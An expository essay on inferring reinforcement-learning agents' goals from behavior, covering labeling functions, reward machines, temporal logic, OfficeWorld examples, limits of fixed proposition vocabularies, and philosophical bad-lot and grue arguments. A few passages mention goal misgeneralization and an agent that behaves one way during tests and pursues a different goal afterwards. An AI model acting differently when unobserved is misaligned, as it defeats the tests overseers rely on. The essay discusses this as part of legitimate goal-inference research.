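# Atomic propositions and labeling functions in the inference of an agent's goals

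## Observations, propositions and goal hypotheses

Goal inference is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its behavior. The agent can be a person or a robot, but in research on formal goal languages it is usually a program trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favor the actions that lead to higher rewards.

One approach treats goal inference as a search. A researcher picks a formal language, has a computer generate descriptions of goals in that language, and keeps the descriptions that fit the agent's behavior. Each description is a *goal hypothesis*, which may be a logical formula, a small state machine or a program. It combines simple statements about the world, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". Someone has to choose those statements and connect them to the data before the computer can combine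 them.

### Why anyone would list goals

People can write the reward that trains an agent without knowing the agent's goal. They know which behavior earned reward in the training situations, but several goals may fit that behavior equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma that if training is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the different one in new situations (goal misgeneralization).

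In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one color and one shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. These mazes could not separate the hypotheses "reach a red cross", "reach a cross" and "reach something red". They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, which could separate these hypotheses, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Training had never constrained that choice, but the agents chose coherently enough that a model giving each object a single score correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs held back from fitting. Shape tended to matter more than color.

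Testing listed candidates is also a practical way to infer a goal from a partial record of behavior. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns one policy per candidate goal from demonstrations and scores an unfinished stretch of behavior against each policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly, which few real agents do.

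Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued for writing candidate goals in a logic in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They were responding to two complaints about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward function from behavior: people may find the function hard to explain, and it cannot represent complex goals that unfold over time. They proposed inferring a formula instead, with separate scores for how well the formula explains the behavior and how complicated it is.

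### From a path to a trace

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may be random, assigning a probability to each action. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

OfficeWorld is a standard toy environment for these ideas and the running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The version in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) is a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The marked cells are a coffee machine, a mail point, an office, four places named A, B, C and D, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them.

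Those marks supply eight *atomic propositions*, statements with no logical parts that are true or false at each moment. An atomic proposition is often built from a *predicate*, a property or relation that can hold of things. For example, "the cup is on the table" is built from the predicate "on". The set of predicates or propositions available for building hypotheses is the *vocabulary*, written $\mathcal{P}$.

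The *labeling function* connects the vocabulary to the environment:

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

The labeling function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns the set of propositions that are now true, called the *label*. Each label is a member of $2^{\mathcal{P}}$, the collection of all subsets of the set of propositions $\mathcal{P}$. In OfficeWorld only the new cell matters, so moving left from cell (4, 6) to the coffee machine at (3, 6) gives the label {coffee}. Other propositions also depend on the action. In an environment from *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), one proposition is true exactly when the agent pushed a button with its last action.

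Applying $L$ along a trajectory yields a *trace*, the sequence of labels. Parac and colleagues give this short path: start at (4, 6), go left to the coffee machine, go right again, then down twice to the office at (4, 4). Its trace is

$$\{\},\ \{\text{coffee}\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{\text{office}\}$$

The grid has 108 cells, but the labeling function returns only nine different labels because no marked cell carries two different marks. Each proposition has its own label, and every unmarked cell gets the empty set. Two routes to the coffee machine that pass through different unmarked cells in the same number of steps therefore have the same trace. This lets a learner work with nine symbols and ignore the map. It is safe only if the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that Parac and colleagues state explicitly.

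*Grounding* a symbol means tying it to the observations in which it holds. Here the grounding is a simple list of marked cells. A robot with a camera may need a trained image classifier to determine when "the light is on" holds.

### The Coffee task as a reward machine

In the Coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. The agent's current cell is not enough to determine this reward, because reaching the office earns 1 only if the agent has already visited the coffee machine.

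A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that reads labels. Parac and colleagues define it as a tuple with seven parts, which can be written $(\mathcal{P}, U, u_0, u_A, u_R, \delta_u, \delta_r)$:

- $\mathcal{P}$ is the vocabulary of propositions;
- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, separate from the states of the environment;
- $u_0$, $u_A$ and $u_R$ are three of those machine states: the one where the machine starts, the accepting state (task done) and the rejecting state (failure beyond repair);
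- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$ gives the next machine state from the current one and the label;
- $\delta_r : U \times U \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for each move between machine states.

For the Coffee task, $u_0$ means "no coffee yet" and a further state $u_1$ means "coffee collected". The label {coffee} moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and {office} moves it from $u_1$ to $u_A$ with a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a broken decoration ends the episode with no reward, which makes {decoration} a move to $u_R$. Any other label leaves the machine where it is. Running the example path through it gives:

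| Move | Cell | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | {} | $u_0$ | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | $u_A$ | 1 |

If the agent had gone straight down from the start, the trace would have been {}, {}, {office}. The machine would still be in $u_0$ and the reward would be 0, even though the agent would have ended in the same cell.

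Definitions differ slightly between papers. In the simple version, each machine state outputs a number, while in the more general version of Toro Icarte and colleagues it outputs a reward function over environment states and actions. In both, the machine changes state based only on the labels.

### The same goal in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a goal as a formula that is true or false of an entire trace. It takes the atomic propositions and the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Over finite traces, in the definitions of Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, a proposition is true at a position if the label there contains it, and for any formulas φ and ψ:

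- **X** φ ("next") is true at a position if there is a following position and φ is true there;
- **F** φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position;
- **G** φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position;
- φ **U** ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. The Coffee task, "eventually coffee, and after that eventually office", becomes

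$$\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\ \text{office})$$

In the example trace, the office label comes last, so "eventually office" is true at all five positions. Coffee is true only at the second position, so the part in parentheses is true there, and the whole formula is therefore true at the start. The nesting encodes the order, so the formula is false on a trace that visits the office first and the coffee machine afterwards, never returning to the office. The flat version **F** coffee ∧ **F** office is true on that trace. Adding ∧ **G** ¬decoration expresses the rule against breaking anything.

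"Until" becomes useful when something must not happen in between. Roy and Huang's example is a delivery robot with two propositions and the goal

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pickup} \to \mathbf{X}(\neg \text{pickup}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{deliver}))$$

which requires a later delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup before it. The trace {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies the formula; {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} does not.

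LTL formulas are often translated into finite-state machines that give a reward on reaching an accepting state. Reward machines can also give different rewards for different outcomes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a variant of the coffee world in which bringing strong coffee to the office earns a reward of 2 and weak coffee earns 1. The learner recovered both values, and the machine it inferred had one wrong transition that did not affect optimal behavior. In the basic coffee world, it inferred exactly the correct machine. This is one of the clearest successes in goal inference, and it depended on symbols that matched the task: one each for coffee, the office and decorations, and in the variant a separate symbol for each strength of coffee.

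### What the designer supplies

Before any of these methods can start inferring, a designer has put three things in place.

1. The propositions. In OfficeWorld someone decided that coffee, mail, the office, decorations and four named places deserve symbols, and that the other cells do not.
2. A detector for each proposition, which together make up the labeling function.
3. The rules of combination: which operators a formula may use and how large it may grow, or how many states a machine may have, usually with a preference for the smallest hypothesis that fits.

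The number of combinations to search can be enormous. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) count $M^K$ goals of the form "eventually this, then eventually that" for $M$ propositions and $K$ events in order. Eight propositions give 64 goals with two events, including the Coffee task, and 512 with three. Roy and Huang search a wider range of formulas, limiting each formula's size and how deeply its temporal operators nest, and handle up to 5.1 million candidates. Their learner picks two formulas that disagree, constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable, which eliminates at least one of the two. When it compared all rivals, it identified all 36 targets, with fewer than seven questions on average in addition to ten initial traces. But the guarantee behind this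 result assumes that the target is in the class being searched, and every formula in that class uses only the propositions fixed at the outset, so better questions cannot add a missing proposition.

The same holds when the agent is a trained network in a rich environment. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, searched for temporal formulas describing how an agent played combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. They first wrote a feature extractor that turned replays into true-or-false features, such as the types of units present, the size of each force and how groups moved relative to the enemy, and used these features as the atomic propositions. They then grouped the traces by similar behavior and searched for formulas describing the strategies in each group. The formulas were easy to understand, but a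 strategy could appear in one only if the extractor recorded the features needed to express it.

### Learning the machine, keeping the labels

When Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, people wrote the machines by hand. Two early methods for learning them followed in 2019, each for a different setting.

Toro Icarte's group wanted a machine that could serve as memory for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. In one test, the agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears in one of two others, and the agent has to remember where it has looked. The method takes the propositions and the labeling function as input, gathers traces, and searches for the machine whose states best predict which labels can come next. Agents using the learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie test, where several standard deep-learning methods made little progress.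 The standard methods also received the detectors' output, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. In their 2021 account, the group acknowledged a limitation of working with labels. Suppose a hidden force pushes the agent down and a button switches it off. Pressing the button changes how likely each movement is, but not which labels are possible, so the search may miss a machine that tracks the force. The group also wrote that choosing proper detectors could be an obstacle to using the method, and called for ways to automate that choice.

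Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an agent that sees the full state and receives rewards without knowing what determines them. Their algorithm keeps a guess at the reward machine and uses it to train a policy. When an episode's rewards differ from those the guess predicts, the algorithm stores the episode's labels and rewards, then infers the smallest machine consistent with all the stored episodes. If episodes are long enough, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. In a driving task it converged in under 100,000 training steps, while the methods it was compared with still earned almost no reward after as many as two million. The propositions in that task include whether the car is on a priority road, and the setup assumes that the car senses this correctly.

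Both methods learn from rewards, which an outside observer of a finished agent may not have. Kasenberg and Scheutz and the Bayesian study of the coffee world use behavior instead. The reward-based and behavior-based methods both assume that a correct labeling function is available. In 2020 Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that the existing methods for learning reward machines all "assume access to a correct labelling function", and that nobody knew how to learn the machine and the labeling function together.

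Six years later, much of the field still works this way. Parac and colleagues drop the assumption that detectors are accurate but keep a finite set of propositions. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes also keep a finite set in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026). Their method allows for corrupted traces but corrects them only by adding or deleting symbols from that set. In robotics, Zoellner and colleagues start from a fixed vocabulary and a known labeling function, and in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) adapter code for each benchmark gives predicates such as "on" and "closed" their concrete definitions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, mentions methods that learn a predicate's numerical thresholds, such as the distance at which "near the wall" becomes true, though someone must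 still have chosen to measure distance to the wall. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) goes further and treats both the reward machine and the labeling function as unknown.

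## What a fixed set of propositions cannot express

If two trajectories have the same trace, every goal hypothesis built from those labels must treat the two alike, even if the agent went to different places along the way. If the agent's goal depends on that difference, no search over the vocabulary can find the goal.

### Two trajectories, one trace

If two trajectories share the trace $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n$, every LTL formula over the vocabulary has the same truth value on both, and every reward machine whose rewards are determined by its own states gives both the same rewards.

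The proof for formulas is by induction on their structure. A proposition $p$ is true at position $i$ exactly when $p$ belongs to $\ell_i$, and the two trajectories share $\ell_i$, so $p$ has the same truth value on both. Now suppose that φ and ψ each have the same truth values on both trajectories at every position. The values of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ at position $i$ depend only on φ and ψ at $i$, so they match too. **X** φ depends on φ at the next position, **F** φ and **G** φ depend on φ from position $i$ onward, and φ **U** ψ depends on both formulas from position $i$ onward, so these also match. Every formula is built in finitely many such steps, so its values match at every position. A trace satisfies a formula exactly when the formula is true at the first position, so the traces of the two trajectories satisfy the same formulas.

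A reward machine starts in $u_0$ on both trajectories. If it is in the same state on both before label $\ell_i$, then $\delta_u$ gives the same next state and $\delta_r$ gives the same reward. By induction, the machine states and rewards are the same on both trajectories at every step.

The more general kind of reward machine also passes through the same machine states on both trajectories, but it can give them different rewards because its reward functions take the raw state as input. Someone has to write or learn those functions, which again requires choosing features.

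The same limit applies to any logic more powerful than LTL, and to any computer program, if the trace is its only input.

### Counting the goals left out

Consider a grid of 16 cells, four by four. A goal of the form "reach one of these cells" picks out a set of cells, and there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such sets. Suppose the vocabulary has two propositions, "top" (the agent is in the upper half) and "left" (the agent is in the left half). Their four possible labels divide the grid into quadrants. A formula without temporal operators cannot separate two cells in the same quadrant, so it can only define sets made of whole quadrants, and there are $2^4 = 16$ of those. In general, $k$ propositions allow at most $2^k$ labels and $2^{2^k}$ sets, until the grid runs out of cells:

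| Propositions | Labels, at most | Definable sets, at most | Share of all 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 100% |

Four propositions are enough only if they give each cell a different label, as the four binary digits of a cell's number would. Propositions that are meaningful to people rarely divide a map so efficiently. OfficeWorld's eight propositions yield nine labels, which can define 512 of the roughly $3 \times 10^{32}$ possible sets of cells.

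These counts exaggerate the practical loss, since most of the missing sets are scattered cells that nobody would propose as a goal. But some ordinary goals are missing too. If one cell in the top-left quadrant holds a battery charger, "reach the charger" is not among the 16.

### When memory replaces a missing label

Temporal formulas can sometimes do better, because earlier labels carry information about where the agent is now. Picture a corridor of four cells. The agent starts at the left end, the second cell has the coffee machine, the third has the mail point, and the two ends have no label. The ends look identical to the labeling function. Still, the agent can only produce a mail label followed directly by an empty one by stepping onto the right end, so

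$$\mathbf{F}(\text{mail} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\neg\text{mail} \wedge \neg\text{coffee}))$$

is true exactly when the agent gets there.

A fifth cell, also without a label, could lie beyond the fourth. If the agent has to change cells at every step, two empty labels in a row after the mail point mean that it has reached the fifth cell, so a formula can still express that goal. But if the agent can wait in place, waiting in the fourth cell produces the same trace as walking on to the fifth, and by the proof above no formula or machine can distinguish the two.

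The labels can express a goal only if every possible trajectory that achieves it has a different trace from every possible trajectory that does not. A finite machine can represent the goal only if it also requires finite memory. Walls, one-way doors and rules of movement limit which trajectories are possible, so they can make a small set of propositions sufficient, though adding one action can make it insufficient again.

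### A coffee delivery that no machine encodes

The same failure can occur when the right propositions are all present but the labeling function applies one of them wrongly. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, give an example in a small office of ten cells:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
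| **Top row** | start | coffee | | | |
| **Bottom row** | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sensor is right everywhere except in the fourth cell of the top row, where it reports an obstacle that is not there. A safe route runs along the top row to that cell and then down to the office. A bad route turns down one cell earlier, through a real obstacle. Both produce the trace

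$$\{\},\ \{\text{coffee}\},\ \{\},\ \{\text{obstacle}\},\ \{\text{office}\}$$

but the safe route earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. A reward machine must pay them equally, so no reward machine over these labels encodes the task. (Verginis and colleagues use a bad route through both obstacles, which repeats the obstacle label. The route through one obstacle makes the traces match exactly.)

A machine can still encode the reward despite some wrong labels. In a variant of the task, for example, the agent may bring either coffee or water, and the sensor labels water as coffee. This error does not matter because the task treats the two drinks alike.

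The algorithm of Verginis and colleagues copes by revising the labels while it learns. For each cell and proposition it stores a probability $b$ that the proposition is true there. Let $O_T$ be the chance that the sensor gives a positive reading when the proposition is true, and $O_F$ the chance when it is false. A positive reading changes the probability to

$$b' = \frac{b\,O_T}{b\,O_T + (1-b)\,O_F}$$

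The algorithm puts a proposition in the label when its probability is at least one half, and infers a reward machine from stored episodes as Xu and colleagues do. If the probabilities then shift by more than a set threshold, it discards the machine, the stored episodes and the learned action values, and starts again with the new labels. While the labels are wrong, there may be no correct machine, and the search could keep producing larger ones. A cap on the number of machine states stops the search, and the agent continues with the last valid guess.

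In simulated houses, the task was to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. The algorithm found a machine on all 75 test floor plans under each of four sensor models, and the median run reached full reward after 40,000 to 49,000 training steps. Without label updates, the search took too long on 12 of the plans, and the median on the rest was about 190,000 steps. In OfficeWorld, a sensor that was always wrong worked as well as one that was always right, because the algorithm had access to the error rates. A sensor with $O_T = O_F$ would be useless, since its readings would never change $b$.

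The guarantee of convergence assumes that the estimated labels eventually become correct everywhere. It also requires episodes far longer than the 2,000-step OfficeWorld runs, so the good results there are empirical. The propositions are also fixed in advance, and in the houses they were kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, office and indoor. The method can learn that a cell is in the kitchen and not the bathroom, but it cannot learn that the task depends on which room has a window.

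### New names and new observations

Adding propositions can help, but not if they are defined from the existing ones. If "corner office" is defined as top ∧ left in the 16-cell grid, any two cells that had the same label before still do, because the new symbol's value follows from the old ones. Definitions that refer to the past, such as "the agent has already been in the top half", don't help either, because their values follow from the trace, so equal traces stay equal.

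Adding a name defined from existing propositions does not distinguish any trajectories that were previously indistinguishable, but it can still affect the search. The name makes some formulas shorter, so a search with a size limit may reach a formula that was previously too long, and a learner that prefers short formulas may rank them differently.

Adding a "charger" proposition with its own detector separates the charger cell from the other three cells in the top-left quadrant. This raises the number of labels in use from four to five and the number of definable sets from 16 to 32. The detector needs information that the old labels don't contain, which must come from a sensor or some part of the raw state that the labeling function had ignored.

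Quantifiers are a more sophisticated way to combine propositions. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) introduces reward machines whose transitions can carry conditions such as "some blue checkpoint" or "all yellow checkpoints". The test environment is a grid of numbered, colored checkpoints. When the agent steps on a checkpoint, the labeling function returns a fact such as "checkpoint 4 is blue". The condition "all yellow checkpoints" becomes true once the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state.

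One task was to visit any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7 and finally the goal. The method inferred the correct machine in 12.8 seconds in its final inference step, while a learner restricted to ordinary propositions hit its one-hour time limit. On the simpler task of visiting all the yellow checkpoints and then the goal, the times were 1.0 and 16.3 seconds, respectively. Reusing the simpler machine also made learning much faster on grids with four and six yellow checkpoints instead of two.

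The learner is not given a list of predicates. It collects them from the traces, which contain "yellow" and "blue" only because the labeling function put them there. For a fixed set of checkpoints, "all yellow" is shorthand for a list, so a larger ordinary machine can express the same task. If the checkpoints also differed in size and the labels omitted size, the learner could at best list the large ones by number, and that list would be useless in a new grid. Ardon and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the learner finds the target after finitely many counterexamples if the target is in the hypothesis space. Quantifiers cannot put it there when the relevant predicate is missing.

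### Confidence among the listed goals

A researcher might hope that a missing goal would at least show up as uncertainty. In Bayesian inference it need not. Given behavior $D$ and a set $H$ of goal hypotheses, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The sum runs only over $H$, so the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 even if the true goal is not on the list.

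Suppose an agent in the 16-cell grid ends on the charger cell in all ten observed episodes. The candidate goals are the 15 non-empty sets of cells that "top" and "left" can define, all equally probable beforehand. Assume that an agent with one of these goals ends on each cell of its set equally often. "Reach the top-left quadrant" then gives the observed behavior a probability of $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. This is a poor fit, but the next-best candidates, sets of eight cells, give only $(1/8)^{10}$. The quadrant's probability therefore rises to 99.7%, and after twenty such episodes it would be 99.9997%.

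If we add the charger proposition and give the goal "reach the charger" the same prior probability, the probability of the quadrant falls to about one in a million, because the new goal predicts the ten episodes with certainty. The behavior is the same in both calculations, so the 99.7% measured only how much better the quadrant fit that behavior than the other sets on the list did.

### The best of a bad lot

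Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades. Bas van Fraassen objected to "inference to the best explanation", which means believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence, because that hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) say in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the inference needs an extra premise, namely that we have not overlooked an explanation as good as the best one we have.

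Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compares believing the top-ranked theory to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. Lipton then tries to answer this objection, partly by ranking a theory against its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, replies that a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "someone broke in" explains the scene but its negation does not, so comparing the two is uninformative.

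Dellsén's reply applies well to goals. "The agent wants something other than the top-left quadrant" assigns no probability to any behavior until someone says what else the agent might want. Adding a catch-all hypothesis of random behavior may not help. In the charger example, the list already includes an equivalent hypothesis, "reach any cell", and the quadrant is favored over it by a factor of about a million.

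Lipton also argues that the objection undermines itself. Scientists rank new theories using background theories, so they can rank reliably only if those background theories are mostly true. But the background theories were once candidates too, so the truth must often have been among the candidates. Dellsén rejects this answer as well. Even if it works for science, it is weak for goal inference, because an observer with perfect detectors for "top" and "left" can rank quadrants with perfect reliability even if no one has thought of the charger.

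Other philosophers change the rule of inference or the standard of justification. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, would allow the inference only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. For goal inference, this would mean justifying the choice of vocabulary before trusting the ranking of hypotheses. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification comes from comparing rivals. The corresponding check in practice is to measure how well the best hypothesis fits the data, regardless of how its rivals do. A poor fit can be a sign that something is missing, as it would be if the agent made ten visits to the same one of four cells.

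The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to address how often the true hypothesis is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their own evidence already supported. When Aristotelian mechanics was dominant, for example, the available evidence also supported the Cartesian and Newtonian theories, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that present theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Critics have questioned this inference from past to present. Ruhmkorff (2011) argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford has not supplied evidence that such rivals are likely. Philip Kitcher's response is to ask for the rival explanation first and then consider whether it is serious.

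Part of Kitcher's demand is easy to meet for a fixed vocabulary, because anyone can name a feature that the labels omit and construct a goal that depends on it. Testing whether the agent cares about that feature requires an observation that the old labels did not record.

### The price of a richer vocabulary

Omissions are dangerous, but each added distinction creates more hypotheses for the data to rule out. Suppose a test can show whether a given cell counts as success for the agent, for example because the agent stops there. With only the labels "top" and "left", four tests, one per quadrant, leave exactly one of the 16 candidate sets of success cells. If every cell has its own label, the same four tests leave the other 12 cells open, and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ sets remain. All of these sets fit the observations so far, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next.

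A small vocabulary of propositions gives one answer, which may be wrong, while a large one includes the right answer among thousands of others. Learners usually choose the shortest formula that fits, but a formula's length depends on the vocabulary. Nelson Goodman showed in the mid-twentieth century that this dependence can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

### Grue, and goals that change after the last test

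Goodman invented the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined before $t$ was green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound with a date in it, while "green" is simple, by arguing that this depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his argument. Let "bleen" mean examined before $t$ and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen, so to them "green" would be the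 compound with a date in it. A reference to time is also not always a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is a respectable predicate in cosmology.

The argument works just as well for goals. Let $t$ be the end of the last test anyone observed, and let "before" be true until then. Define two propositions for OfficeWorld:

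$$\text{cail} = (\text{before} \wedge \text{coffee}) \vee (\neg\text{before} \wedge \text{mail})$$

$$\text{moffee} = (\text{before} \wedge \text{mail}) \vee (\neg\text{before} \wedge \text{coffee})$$

The goals **F** coffee and **F** cail fit every observed test equally well, but after $t$ an agent with the first goal still heads for the coffee machine, while an agent with the second heads for the mail point. **F** coffee is the shorter formula in a vocabulary of coffee, mail and "before", but **F** cail is shorter in a vocabulary of cail, moffee and "before", where coffee has to be written as (before ∧ cail) ∨ (¬before ∧ moffee). Both vocabularies can express the same distinctions, so the preference for short formulas only reflects which symbols the designer started with.

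Leaving "before" out of the vocabulary eliminates **F** cail if nothing else in the labels marks the time, but it also makes it impossible to describe an agent that really changes its behavior after testing. Does that loss matter? The philosopher Andre Kukla proposed a similar rival to every scientific theory, in which the world obeys the theory when observed and something else otherwise. Kyle Stanford dismisses this rival as ordinary skepticism, no more relevant to science than Descartes' evil demon.

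That dismissal is too quick for trained agents, given the risk of goal misgeneralization. Still, a change of goal needs a cause. An agent with no clock or other cue to the date cannot switch goals at $t$, though it can respond if its later surroundings look different from its tests. The rival goals worth testing are therefore those that depend on something in the agent's inputs or memory, a much smaller set than all the predicates that can be defined.

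Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when two hypotheses have equally good records, we should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched. Applied to goals, this rule favors "coffee" over "cail", as any designer would. But entrenchment describes how people choose predicates without ultimately justifying the choice, and Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that it is inadequate even as a solution to Goodman's problem. Entrenchment also reflects human habits of description, and there is no reason to expect a network that learned from pixels to share them.

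W. V. O. Quine appealed instead to *natural kinds*, arguing that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. This gives a better reason to reject "cail", since the coffee machine does not turn into the mail point at time $t$. But it does not help to choose between several natural predicates that all fit. In Brown and Young's mazes, "red" and "cross" are both natural ways to group objects, and no one could tell from the training mazes which of them the agent was pursuing.

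## A goal language written to fit people's games

A designer who does not know which predicates a set of goals will require can collect the goals first, then add predicates until every goal can be described. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Goals as reward-producing programs*. They asked participants to invent games in a simulated bedroom and translated 98 of the games by hand into a formal language, which they extended as they went. The goals are those of people rather than trained agents, but the paper documents in detail where the goal vocabulary came from and what it left out.

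### Games in a simulated bedroom

The bedroom is a 3D simulation with balls, blocks, a bin, a bed, a desk, shelves and other household objects. Participants explored it online and then described a game in ordinary English. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring rule. One participant proposed throwing a ball at a wall and catching it on the rebound, for one point each time. Another proposed building a tower of five particular blocks in a fixed order, for ten points. Participants could play their games and revise them, and the simulator recorded 382 trajectories of their actions and the resulting states.

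Each translated game is a program that must include *preferences* and a scoring rule. Preferences are events or arrangements the player should bring about, such as a ball landing in the bin, and the scoring rule turns them into points. A program can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

The preferences use about two dozen predicates. In the preprint version, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues list how often the 98 programs refer to each one:

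| Predicate | True when | References |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_holds` | the player is holding the object | 327 |
| `in_motion` | the object is moving | 312 |
| `on` | the second object is on the first | 165 |
| `in` | the second object is inside the first | 121 |
| `adjacent` | the two objects are next to each other | 84 |
| `touch` | the two objects are touching | 48 |

The top two make up about half of all references because so many of the games involve throwing.

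### A throw, line by line

The following preference comes from a participant's game. The player has to stand on the rug and throw a ball into the bin.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)` | For some ball *b* and some bin *h*, |
| `(then` | these conditions hold in order, with no gap: |
| `(once (and (on rug agent) (agent_holds ?b)))` | at one moment, the player is on the rug with the ball in hand; |
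| `(hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))` | from then on, the ball is out of the player's hand and moving; |
| `(once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b)))))` | at the end of that stretch, the ball is at rest in the bin. |

The operator `once` requires its condition to be true at a single moment, `hold` requires its condition to stay true until the next one is met, and `then` puts these conditions in order. A scoring rule can count every time the whole sequence occurs, or count it once for each different ball.

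These operators translate into LTL. For one ball and one bin, let *rug* mean that the player is on the rug, *held* that the player is holding the ball, *moving* that the ball is moving and *binned* that it is in the bin. The preference becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{rug} \wedge \text{held} \wedge \mathbf{X}\big((\neg\text{held} \wedge \text{moving})\ \mathbf{U}\ (\neg\text{moving} \wedge \text{binned})\big)\big)$$

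The trace {rug, held}, {rug, moving}, {rug, moving}, {rug, binned} satisfies this formula. If the player instead picks up the ball on the rug, steps off and then throws, the trace is {rug, held}, {held}, {moving}, {binned}. The formula is then false, because the ball is neither flying nor in the bin at the moment after {rug, held}. The player's position therefore matters only at the last moment before release.

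With three balls in the room, `exists` becomes three such formulas joined by "or". Counting and scoring have to happen outside the formula.

The language has no predicate for throwing, so it describes a throw as a ball that leaves the hand and moves. Another participant's preference, which the group named `ballDroppedInBin`, has the same middle and final conditions, but at the start the player stands next to the bin instead of on the rug. A game that rewarded only throws with backspin would need a new predicate, for the reason given in "What a fixed set of propositions cannot express".

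### Running the programs on recorded play

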